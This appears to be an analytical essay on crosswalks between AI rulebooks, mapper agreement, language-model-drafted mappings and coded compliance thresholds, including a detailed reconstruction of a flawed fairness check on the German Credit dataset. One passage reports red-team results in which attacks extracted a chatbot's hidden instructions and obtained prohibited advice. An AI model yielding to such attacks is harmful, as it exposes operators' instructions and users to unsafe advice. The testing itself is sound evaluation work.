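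One table cannot show how common such mistakes are, but other mappings also contain some. Butt and colleagues cite ISO controls that do not exist. Microsoft's crosswalk calls ISO control 3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. The price of the standard may be part of the reason. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, maps its controls to seventeen outside frameworks, but marks the control numbers for ISO/IEC 27001 as "UNVERIFIED" because that information security standard is behind a paywall and only summaries were available.

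A paywall can't explain the wrong reference to Govern 6.3. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues disclose that they used a Claude model to help search the literature and lay out tables, and that they reviewed its output. The disclosure doesn't show whether the wrong references came from the model or from a person.

A short program that checked each reference against the official lists would catch Govern 6.3 and most of the wrong labels. It would miss the pairing of Map 3.5 with Article 13, because both provisions exist and only someone who reads them would notice that they concern different things.

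### When a correct link still misleads

In most crosswalks, one provision links to several others, each of which links to several more. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) discusses this problem in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*. For example, one AI Verify check, Accountability 9.1.1, appears opposite both Govern 4, on an organisation's risk culture, and Govern 5, on engaging with people outside the development team. FPF attributes this to the documents' different purposes, since one is for managing risk and the other is for testing systems.

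Microsoft's table has the same pattern. It links Map 3.5, on human oversight, to three ISO controls. One of them, on system documentation and information for users, also appears beside at least eight other NIST subcategories. The table doesn't show whether meeting Map 3.5 takes one of the three controls, all of them or something more.

FPF clears up part of this for the Singapore crosswalk. It explains that where the table names a whole section of AI Verify, every process in that section is relevant to the NIST outcome, though not necessarily sufficient for it.

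FPF also points out that IMDA and NIST mapped only AI Verify's process checks. They left out its technical tests because the NIST framework has no toolkit to match them to. But FPF shows that the fairness tests produce the kind of measurements NIST suggests under Measure 2.11, on bias. A company that relied only on the table might therefore overlook some of its best evidence.

A mapping between two provisions can be much more useful in one direction than in the other. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), which describes NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity mappings, gives an example. One provision calls for managing identities and credentials, and another calls for controlling access to a cryptographic module, the component that handles encryption. Controlling access to the module is one detail of managing identities and credentials, so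 an organisation that has done only that has barely started on the broader provision.

A vendor's figures illustrate how large the difference might be across whole rulebooks. TheArtOfService's *EU AI Act vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* advertises a mapping for $299. The company divides the AI Act into 43 items and reports that 25 of them "map directly" to the NIST framework. After a review that argued against each proposed link, it judged that a company following NIST would already have evidence for only 11 of the 43. In the opposite direction, work done for the AI Act provided evidence for 48 of NIST's 72 subcategories. TheArtOfService's *AI governance* adds ISO/IEC 42001:

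| Work already done for | Evidence for the AI Act | Evidence for NIST | Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | – | 48 of 72 (67%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| NIST framework | 11 of 43 (26%) | – | 30 of 38 (79%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 17 of 43 (40%) | 34 of 72 (47%) | – |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the mappings are AI-assisted, the company sells them, and its arithmetic is unreliable. For instance, it counts 39 gaps in the AI Act, although 25 mapped items out of 43 would leave 18. The drop from 25 to 11 is still instructive. The larger figure counts items with a possible counterpart, and the smaller one counts items for which a company could show an assessor something useful. A reader who saw only "25 of 43" would probably think more than half the work was done.

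Companies often have a table mapping rulebook A to rulebook B and another mapping B to C, but they can't always combine the two to map A to C. Suppose A covers topics 1 and 2, B covers topics 2 and 3, and C covers topics 3 and 4. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. Combining the tables does work if everything in A is also in B and everything in B is also in C, provided that both mappers compared the same thing, such as meaning. A crosswalk that only lists links doesn't record which case applies.

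Microsoft's table links Map 3.5, on human oversight, to the ISO control on documentation and information for users, and links that control to Measure 3.3, on letting people report problems and appeal against outcomes. Each link is reasonable, but the bank could write a good oversight procedure for its loan officers without giving a rejected applicant any way to appeal.

NIST's catalogue can generate indirect links like this automatically. Keller and colleagues warn that these links are neither verified nor authoritative, and that even a link marked "equal" does not mean that complying with one provision satisfies the other. They recommend using the links to shorten a search. In their example, one requirement leads through a shared control to four provisions in another framework, and a person then reads those four instead of the whole document.

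*AppSec Core* (2026) comes close to measuring how well such indirect comparisons work, though for software security, not AI. It assigns a main objective to each item in several security rulebooks. NIST separately publishes links between its guide to secure software and those rulebooks. Linked items had the same main objective 42.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for randomly shuffled pairs. The links are informative, but more than half join items with different main objectives. Some of those mismatches could be mistakes in the assigned objectives, which no independent expert has reviewed.

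### Differences that no relationship type records

Even a careful label such as "subset" compares only the content of two provisions. Dhiman argues that crosswalks are misleading in places because the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in legal status, in what they govern and in the concept of risk they use. Any one of these differences can make a link misleading, even when the two provisions cover the same subject.

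Legal status determines what happens when a company falls short. The bank breaks the law if it skips an article of the AI Act, but the corresponding NIST subcategory is only voluntary advice. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with a statute.

The number of records a company needs depends on what the rulebook governs. A bank with six high-risk systems can write one data policy for its ISO auditor, but Article 10 applies to each system separately, so the bank also needs six sets of data records. A crosswalk doesn't show this difference because it links the two requirements with a single line.

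Rulebooks can treat risk so differently that one requires work another leaves optional. Dhiman's clearest case is a hospital system that sorts medical scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. As a medical device, it is high-risk under the AI Act. The hospital might test it thoroughly, keep a radiologist in charge of every decision and find that little risk remains. Under NIST's Manage 1.2, organisations prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, so the hospital could reasonably spend its money elsewhere. The AI Act's requirements would still apply in full. A table linking Manage 1.2 to Article 9 of the Act would correctly show that they cover the same subject, but it would mislead a hospital that used it to decide how much work to do.

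Conversely, a chatbot that people turn to in a crisis might do serious harm, and a NIST assessment could rate its risk as high, even if its purpose appears on none of the AI Act's lists.

A mapper could deal with much of this by adding columns to a crosswalk for whether each provision is binding, what it applies to, and what triggers it. Filling them in takes legal knowledge, which may be why the official tables don't have them.

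### How often mappers agree

If two competent people map the same rulebooks and produce different tables, at least one table is unreliable. Keller and colleagues cite inconsistent results from different mappers as one reason for building a shared catalogue. The official AI crosswalks include no figure for how closely their mappers agreed, so the evidence comes from related work.

In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of life sciences rules from different jurisdictions as agreeing, diverging, or impossible to compare because one side was silent. They gave the same label to 90% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was 0.98 for the silence label but only about 0.8 for the agreement and divergence labels. Mappers apparently find it easier to notice that a rule is missing than to judge whether two rules require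 the same thing, which is the judgement crosswalk users need most. Neither person had formal credentials in regulatory affairs, and they worked from differently framed instructions.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares AI policy documents directly. Three AI safety researchers compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with each of two White House documents on fifteen topics, scoring each topic from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). All three gave the same score in eight of the thirty comparisons, while in another eight the standard deviation was above 1. For security in one pair of documents, they gave 0, 2 and 3.

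Semitsu and colleagues describe this agreement as high. It looks weaker to a company deciding whether its security work will transfer, because 0 means no and 3 means partly. The researchers also worked from summaries written by language models, so they never had to find the relevant passages themselves. Starting from the full documents would probably have produced more disagreement.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), the people who labelled clauses of the AI Act and the EU's data protection law scored 0.81 for agreement on a similar scale, but they were software engineers without legal training and could have misread the clauses in the same way. Legal annotators in *AIReg-Bench* (2025) scored only 0.651, though their task was different: they judged compliance with the AI Act.

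A comparison with an outside reference tests accuracy more directly. *AspisAI* (2026) checked seven of its security mappings against NIST's official ones. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family. The paper does not count those three as genuine errors, but an auditor might, because controls in the same family can have different requirements. For example, A.6.2.4 covers testing, while A.6.2.7 covers technical documentation.

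### Drafts by language models

Many new mappings begin as a draft from a language model. Semitsu and colleagues had five models score the same documents that their human researchers had scored. The models' scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1 to 2 points on the six-level scale. Scores also varied more between models than between researchers.

The test probably understates what current models can do, because all five were open-weight models and the prompts included neither worked examples nor detailed scoring rules. But it left out the hardest part, which is extracting the relevant passages and sorting them by topic. Another model had already done that, and nobody measured its mistakes. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using the models to draft comparisons for people to review. They also suggest combining several models, which would reduce random errors but not misreadings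 that all the models had learned.

Legal texts pose a particular difficulty because their provisions depend on one another. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a language-model system that looks for compliance gaps under several rulebooks. It measured how often the system's output was properly grounded in the source text:

| Cross-references in the obligation | Correctly grounded |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
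| One | 93.4% |
| Two | 89.8% |
| Three or more | 84.6% |

The estimate was about 79% for conditional obligations spread over several articles. The AI Act has many such obligations. For example, to find out whether a component is high-risk, a reader may have to check Article 6, then Annex I, then a separate product law.

The same system still did well in practice. Over four months it processed 9,847 regulatory updates alongside the company's manual process and found 24 confirmed gaps that staff had not yet flagged. In a trial with 12 analysts, it cut the time for each update from 47 minutes to 15. Drafts that are right nine times out of ten are a large help to analysts who check them, but relying on them unchecked is a serious risk for a company.

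Some mappings are easier to check because they give reasons that a reader can dispute, not just bare links. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) maps 31 items from the Act to a set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. AI helped to draft the table on 9 November 2026, and Saxton reviewed it the next day. The table rates 17 items as directly covered, 13 as partly covered and one as out of scope. Each row has a confidence rating and an explanation, and many of the explanations describe what is missing. According to the entry on the duty to follow a provider's instructions, for example, no control requires a company to build those instructions into its staff guidance.

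### How mappings age

The first row of Saxton's table is nevertheless out of date. It describes the old Article 4 duty on AI literacy, which the July amendment weakened, and gives its mapping a "high" confidence rating. The error is fairly harmless, but four months had passed and a human review had not caught it.

Dates become outdated even faster. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that the AI Act's obligations bind from August 2026 under the Act "as amended by the 2025 Digital Omnibus package". When their paper appeared in April, the August date was still the law and the Omnibus was only a proposal. The amendment that the EU then adopted postponed the high-risk rules, so a company that copied the sentence into its compliance software would cite the amendment but have the wrong deadline for those rules.

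Official tables also go out of date. NIST's list still has no mapping to the final AI Act, only the January 2023 comparison with the Commission's proposal, and the Microsoft crosswalk is based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard. Tables can be kept up to date when somebody takes responsibility, as when an industry committee replaced one early table, on ISO/IEC 23894, with a revised version in August 2025. If NIST's revision of the AI RMF renumbers or rewrites the subcategories, mappers will have to recheck every table on the list.

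NIST already handles mappings better in cybersecurity. According to Keller and colleagues, each entry in NIST's cybersecurity catalogue records the version of the NIST document it used and the date of the other document, and goes through a 30-day public comment period. The catalogue also shows which mappings' claims NIST has validated. Similar labels on AI crosswalks would let users see when one was out of date, though they would not keep the crosswalks current.

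### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could measure the accuracy of AI crosswalks with blind double mapping, in which separate teams map the same provisions without seeing each other's work. A convincing study would need four parts:

1. **A fixed question.** The organisers choose exact versions of two rulebooks and ask, in each direction, whether evidence that satisfies one provision would also satisfy the other. "Are these related?" is too easy.
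2. **Independent teams.** Each team includes a lawyer and an engineer, and maps the same random sample without an AI draft.
3. **Planted errors.** Reviewers check a finished table into which the organisers have slipped some false links, such as Map 3.5 beside transparency. The share they catch shows how much protection a review provides.
4. **Real evidence.** Assessors who have not seen the mapping receive a company's records for one rulebook and judge them against the other.

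The organisers would have to choose their statistics carefully, because a publisher could truthfully advertise a high agreement rate for two mappings that differ on most of their links. If the AI Act has 43 items and the NIST framework has 72, there are 3,096 possible pairs, and most are unrelated. Suppose two teams each draw 80 links and have 40 in common. They agree on 97% of all pairs, mainly because both left nearly all of them unlinked, but they share only a third of the 120 links that either team drew. Their kappa would be about 0.49.

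Running the same test on language models would show whether a model's draft differs from a team's table more than two teams' tables differ from each other. If teams agreed on which provisions were related but not on whether evidence for one would also satisfy the other, a crosswalk would be useful as an index but risky as a compliance tool. The judgements on real evidence would matter most, because two teams can agree on a link that an assessor would reject.

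## Can a vague legal standard become a number?

An assessor who has the right evidence for a provision still has to decide whether it is good enough. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible bias. Neither article gives a number, but software needs one to return a pass or a fail. Two research teams chose numbers in 2026 and published the results.

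*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 43 pass/fail criteria for generative AI. Open Policy Agent checks some of them before each release and others while the system runs. The paper's opening example is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the chatbot is assessed, staff rebuild the document index, and the chatbot's rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%. On Paul and Nandy's reading, the Act doesn't require a new assessment because the model has not changed.

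| Group of criteria | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | The supplier of the base model has published a summary of its training content |
| Output monitoring | 5 | The wording of answers does not vary with the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender |
| Oversight | 7 | An irreversible action waits for a person's approval |
| Robustness | 9 | The system withstands a large enough share of attacks |
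| Risk registry | 8 | A change in the document collection triggers a new assessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | Nobody can alter the logs without leaving a trace |

Some of these criteria need no threshold. For example, the software detects a rebuilt document collection by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one from the last assessment. Other criteria contain numbers that are not in the Act. The robustness tests must run again within 4 hours after certain changes, and a person must also review the risks within 48 hours after more serious ones. Paul and Nandy's main principle is that a company should declare every such choice, justify it and store it with the result.

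### A threshold that depends on the provider's own claim

For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the threshold from three numbers:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is how far the system may fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The system passes if its measured score reaches the threshold.

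Suppose the floor is 0.90 and a system withstands 93% of the attacks in a test:

| Claimed baseline | Tolerance | Threshold | Result for a score of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Fail |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | Pass |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.90 | Pass |

The provider can change the result by choosing a different tolerance, or make the test easier by claiming a lower score. A system that scored 0.91 would pass if its provider had claimed 0.91, but fail with either tolerance if the provider had claimed 0.95. The rule therefore works well for detecting systems that have got worse since their providers described them, but poorly for detecting systems that were never robust.

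Only the floor protects against low claims, so most of the legal question is who sets it. A benchmark can show what today's systems score, but someone has to decide which score is good enough for a system that advises people about loans. Paul and Nandy add a check that the threshold is no lower than the floor. This check can never fail if the software uses their formula, so it would catch only a threshold that someone had typed in by hand.

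The score is also less precise than it looks beside an exact threshold. Paul and Nandy used 200 attacks in one case study. If a system withstands 93% of 200 attacks drawn at random from all those it might face, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 96%. That range includes every threshold in the table, so chance could decide whether the system passes. A provider that picks its own attacks can influence the result even more than chance does. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the test is only as good as its set of attacks.

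### Eight measurements for biased framing

Bias is harder to measure in a chatbot than in a system that approves or refuses loans, because a chatbot has no single outcome to count. It might give two people the same facts but sound encouraging to one and discouraging to the other. Paul and Nandy replace "framing bias" with eight proxies:

| Proxy | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
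| Risk framing | Words about caution compared with words about opportunity |
| Hedging | How often words such as "may" and "perhaps" appear |
| Recommendation strength | The number of direct instructions |
| Register | The school grade needed to read the answer |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification rate | How often the answer contains a disclaimer or a refusal |
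| Numeric specificity | How many explicit figures the answer offers |

The software sends the chatbot the same request many times and changes one detail about the user, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or apparent gender. It then tests whether any of the eight measurements differs between groups by more than chance would explain. It sets a stricter threshold for each measurement because it is testing eight at once. The chatbot passes if no difference is statistically significant.

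This method can expose a pattern that nobody would notice in a single conversation, but a company can pass by testing too little. Suppose the chatbot gives men and women advice whose strength differs by a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest but real gap, and that the other seven measurements don't differ at all. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect the gap about 4% of the time with 50 answers per group and about 95% of the time with 1,000. A declared significance level therefore means little without a minimum number of answers and a statement of how large a difference matters.

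A difference may also be justified. A chatbot probably should sound more cautious about a large loan when the user has a low income, but it would fail the test for doing so. It could also recommend a more expensive loan to women in the same tone it uses with men, and the test would not detect this because none of the eight measurements covers which loan it recommends. Paul and Nandy describe their proxies as a starting point and accept that these will miss some biases.

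### Two case studies, twelve findings

Paul and Nandy tested the criteria on two business systems. One was a chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day for a regulated advisory service. They classed it as high-risk under the Annex III entry on creditworthiness, though they don't explain how an advisory chatbot evaluates creditworthiness. A team of lawyers and engineers audited it by hand and confirmed eight problems, and the software found the same eight.

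| Problem | What the software needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Staff rebuilt the document collection without a new assessment | A comparison of fingerprints |
| The logs did not record the setting that controls how much answers vary | A check for a missing entry |
| Reviewers read only 50 answers a day | A required sample size |
| Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks | A robustness threshold |
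| A third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples had no recorded source | A check for missing records |
| Nobody had tested the chatbot for bias | The eight proxies and a significance level |
| The risk register left out an ability that the model gained in fine-tuning | A comparison of the model's abilities with the register |
| Staff changed the chatbot's instructions three times without a compliance review | A comparison of the change history with the reviews |

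The match is weaker evidence about thresholds, because five of the eight problems are missing records or missed steps, which an auditor can find without relying on a contested number. Even for attacks and bias, an auditor could have recorded a problem just because nobody had run tests. The study doesn't show that the auditors would have chosen the same thresholds as the software, which is what a company would most want to know.

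In the software's robustness tests, 23% of attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy write that both figures "exceeded" the threshold, but their threshold is a minimum score for withstanding attacks, so presumably they mean the chatbot fell short of it. If an 8% attack success rate counted as a failure, the threshold must have been above 0.92. They don't publish the threshold or the floor, baseline and tolerance used to set it. Since the company had never run such tests, it is also unclear what baseline it could have claimed in its documentation.

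The audit took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the software, a saving of 75%. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so most of the saving came from automating evidence collection. The benefit is plausible, especially for a company that often releases new versions. But the figure comes from one chatbot, and Paul and Nandy don't report how long it took to write the criteria or set the thresholds, how many false alarms there were, or whether the people who wrote the criteria had already seen the audit's results.

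The other system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. Here the software matched four out of four findings:

- The generated content carried no machine-readable mark, as Article 50 requires.
- Descriptions of beauty products varied with the customer's demographics (Article 10).
- Nobody had recorded which products and customers dominated the past advertising copy used for fine-tuning (Article 11).
- The safety filter let through 34% of 150 claims that were technically true but misleading (Article 15).

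Paul and Nandy describe this system as limited-risk. As they explain, Articles 10, 11 and 15 bind only high-risk systems, so the missing mark was the only breach of a duty that applied to this system. The other three findings may still matter, because misleading claims can break consumer law and a company may choose to hold all its systems to the high-risk standard. But Paul and Nandy list them as compliance failures without giving any such reason.

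The most likely explanation is that the auditors and the software both worked through the same list of articles without first checking which ones applied. Paul and Nandy say their software assumes someone has already determined a system's risk class, but it could at least use that class to switch off the criteria that don't apply. The perfect agreement between auditors and software includes three findings that both probably got wrong.

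Paul and Nandy describe three of the twelve findings as serious enough for a penalty: the chatbot's lack of human oversight, its lack of continuous risk management, and the missing mark on the marketing content. Because the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules, the two chatbot findings could not lead to a penalty under those rules before December 2027.

### How many answers must a person read?

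The chatbot's reviewers read 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%. The software calculated how many they would need to read to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence", and Paul and Nandy report that 50 was far too few. Whether they are right depends on what "detect" means.

If it means finding at least one bad answer when 5% of answers are bad, the reviewers need a sample of *n* answers for which

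1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest such *n* is 59. Fifty answers give a 92% chance of finding a bad one, so the reviewers fell only slightly short.

If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

By this standard, 50 answers are far too few. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which half the answers might be bad. If the share of bad answers is probably close to 5%, about 73 answers are enough.

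The same phrase could therefore require 59, 73 or 385 answers a day, and Paul and Nandy don't give the number their software used. The percentage they report doesn't help much either, because a sample of 50 answers is almost as informative about 12,000 answers as about 1,200. A rule that required reviewers to read a fixed percentage would mostly penalise busy systems. Reviewers could also combine samples from different days, and two ordinary days would give them 100 answers.

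These figures don't settle whether the sampling satisfies Article 14. The customer has already received the answer by the time a reviewer reads it. That may be acceptable for harmless questions, but if the chatbot has told someone to take out a ruinous loan, reviewing a larger sample the next morning doesn't help that person. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad answer they read.

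### An American hiring rule in a European loan check

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried their OSCAL software on the German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 borrowers, of whom 700 had good credit records and 300 had bad ones. The software checked the data before training and the model afterwards:

| Check | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad records | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
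| Gender ratio in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender difference in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The gender ratio has the best-documented threshold of the five. It comes from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use as a first test for discrimination in hiring. If an employer selects applicants from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of a harmful effect. This is only a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can still be unlawful and a larger one may be due to chance.

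Venturalítica's *60-Second Quickstart*, a guide from the company that Cilla Ugarte founded, shows how quickly the legal question disappears. Its first line requires that a model not discriminate against protected groups, the second turns this into a ratio above 0.8, and the third is program code. The 0.8 threshold comes from a hiring guideline from another continent, which the guide adopts in moving from the first line to the second.

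Other thresholds have less justification. The documentation doesn't explain why the minimum ratio is only 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender. Venturalítica's *Full Lifecycle* sets the minimum accuracy at 0.70. Since 70% of the borrowers had good records, a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and could pass. Venturalítica's *Policy Authoring Guide* lists 0.80 as a typical minimum, which the trial's model would have missed by half a percentage point.

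Accuracy is a doubtful proxy here in any case. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a cost table that treats approving a bad borrower as five times worse than refusing a good one. By that table, approving all 1,000 people would cost the bank 1,500 points and refusing them all would cost 700, even though approving everyone is more accurate.

The balance check's description doesn't match its calculation. According to Venturalítica's *Level 1*, a lesson for engineers, rejected loans should make up at least 20% of the dataset. Bad records make up 30%, but the software reported 0.429, which is the 300 bad records divided by the 700 good ones. A dataset with 170 bad records and 830 good ones would score 0.205 and pass, even though only 17% of its records are bad.

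### Where 0.818 came from

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report the "positive rate" behind the gender check, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. These give a ratio of 27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787, which is below 0.80, yet their table lists 0.818 and a pass.

Part of the confusion is over what "positive" means. Overall, 30% of borrowers in the dataset had bad records. The two rates, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, lie on either side of 30%, so they must be the rates of bad credit. The rates of good credit are then 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, a ratio of 0.897. The same data fail the four-fifths test if the software counts bad records and pass if it counts good ones.

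The American rule compares rates of selection, so the good outcome would be the natural choice. But some models select people for a penalty, like the one in Oracle's software library documentation, *Fairness Metrics*, that flags loan applicants as high-risk. Any rule that uses a ratio therefore has to state which outcome it compares. The choice doesn't affect a rule that limits the difference between the groups' rates, because the gap is 7.48 percentage points either way.

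Neither calculation produces 0.818, but the figure can be derived from the software's documentation and the original data. The software takes "gender" from a column called Attribute9, which combines sex with marital status, so the gender check compares several groups. A common method, described in *Group Fairness Metrics*, divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a Penn State course page, gives the percentages needed to reconstruct the groups, though its headings for good and bad credit are swapped.

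| Code | Label in the 1994 dataset | Borrowers | Good records | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| 3 | Single men | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |

The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.600 / 0.734, or 0.818. The check was supposed to compare women with men, but it compared divorced or separated men with single men. The result also depended heavily on a group of 50 men. With one more bad record in that group, the ratio would have been 0.791 and the check would have failed.

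Even the figures of 35.16% and 27.68% don't compare women with men, because the 1994 labels are wrong. *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition, assigns code 2 to both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column. The men with code 3 were married or widowed, not single, so the 0.818 still compares men with men. After the data check, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues gave some borrowers more weight in the training data to reduce the gender gap. By their formula, good borrowers in the supposedly female group, which includes the single men, would count for about 8% more.

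Many researchers have made the same mistake. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, found that studies kept extracting sex from the column for years after the correction, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still does. The error is also built into Venturalítica's software, which, according to its *Column Binding*, automatically recognises "Attribute9" as a name for gender. An engineer could therefore run the check without looking at what the column contains.

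The data have other limits as a test of lending. They come from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975 and record whether people who received a loan kept to the contract, not whether the bank approved them. The dataset also includes a far higher share of bad records than the bank really had, which affects the ratio. If only 5% of the borrowers had bad records, spread across the groups in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 0.97 instead of 0.818.

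The one failure, on age, is hardly more informative. Venturalítica's lesson applies the ratio to "raw age" in years, so people aged 41 and 42 appear to belong to different groups. With 1,000 borrowers spread over several dozen ages, some groups must be very small, and a few unlucky borrowers could produce a ratio of 0.286. Wider age bands would give a steadier result, but someone would have to choose them.

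Cilla Ugarte and colleagues mainly wanted to show that software could produce compliance records in a standard format, and it did. They also published their code and the rates for each group, without which nobody could have traced the error. But the trial produced a well-formed record that cited a threshold and reported a pass for gender, even though the data didn't include gender. An auditor who checked only the file would have had no reason to doubt the pass.

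Venturalítica's software skips a check by default if it can't calculate the measurement a policy calls for. The *API Reference* describes a strict mode that reports an error instead and switches on by itself in automated release pipelines. An engineer who runs the checks by hand could receive a report that shows no failures but leaves out some of the checks.

### Who could settle the numbers?

Paul and Nandy expect people to disagree with their thresholds. They reply that an assessor can see how a company arrived at a declared number and contest it, while a number in an auditor's head stays hidden. They claim only to have made the subjectivity visible. When a court or regulator settles a question, a company can change one value in a file without rewriting the software. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues take a similar view.

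This answers the complaint that code hides value judgements, but only if the company declares enough. In the OSCAL trial, the threshold of 0.80 had a citation, but the mistakes were in the column, the outcome and the groups. A useful declaration for a fairness check would also have to state which outcome the software counts, how it forms the groups, how small a group may be, where the data come from and what each column means. For the chatbot's attack tests, it would have to list the attacks and explain how the company chose them.

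Someone must also have the authority to accept or reject a declared number. Standards bodies could supply much of the method by defining how to calculate a robustness score and how many attacks, of which kinds, a test needs. They could also set minimum scores for particular uses, so that a provider could no longer make the test easier by claiming less. When Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2026, the harmonised standard closest to completion, prEN 18286, was still open for public comment. It covers quality management, so it would not set a minimum robustness score for a credit adviser.

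Regulators would have to settle questions of scope and procedure, such as whether reading a sample of answers after delivery counts as human oversight, and for which kinds of decision, or how large a gap between groups should prompt an investigation. Regulators would also help companies a great deal by publishing the thresholds they had accepted and refused, with reasons, so that other providers could compare their own numbers with real decisions.

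Courts would decide whether a particular system complied with the law. Paul and Nandy hope that such rulings will eventually allow companies to calibrate their thresholds. Courts would then have to record the measurements as well as the result. A ruling that a chatbot's robustness was not "appropriate" helps other providers only if they can find out that it withstood, say, 92% of a known set of attacks. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, the first such rulings are probably years away.

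## What happened when rules became programs and checklists

The AI Act's main high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody knows how coded versions of them will work in practice. Other laws have a longer record. In three experiments, researchers gave several people the same legal text and compared the programs they wrote. Australia automated part of its welfare system, and New York City reduced fairness in hiring to a ratio that employers must publish.

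The failures had three causes. Sometimes the people who designed a system misread the rule or replaced it with something easier. Sometimes they applied the rule correctly but measured too little to serve its purpose. And sometimes an adequate check existed but nobody enforced it. Better code can prevent many misreadings, but it does much less to fix narrow measures and weak enforcement.

### Different programs from the same law

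For a paper they presented at Stanford, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti gave 52 programmers the speed readings from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment, the programmers worked separately, and their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The programs varied this much even though speeding looks like an ideal offence to automate, since a car is either above the limit or not.

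Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that computer science students at the US military academy at West Point wrote programs to issue speeding tickets, using readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius. The students agreed on when a car was over the limit but differed over what counts as one offence. There had been no need to define this in law, because a police officer stops a car once. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends ten minutes above the limit, one program could issue a single ticket and another could issue 600.

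The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to ignore. Police usually allow a margin of 5 to 10 miles per hour, and hills pushed the test car over the limit even with the cruise control set correctly. A program that enforced the exact limit punished drivers whom an officer would have let go.

Shay and colleagues gave some of the programmers a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had both checked. They concluded that programs will vary widely unless a legislature or police force takes such precautions and tests the software rigorously. A specification makes the programs consistent, but its author has to decide how many tickets a long stretch of speeding deserves. AI rules can also leave open how to count violations. A chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day gives about 500 answers an hour, so if a faulty update makes every answer break a rule for an hour,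 a monitor could report one incident or 500.

Coders with legal training also produce different programs from the same law. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each coded the same sections of the country's Copyright Act. They used a language in which a coder defines basic terms, such as "the work is a literary work", and then combines them into if–then rules. In the first week they were not allowed to confer. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on definitions of the key terms, and then each coded a new set of sections alone. The researchers compared the three files as submitted, and again after standardising names, tenses and formatting.

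| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

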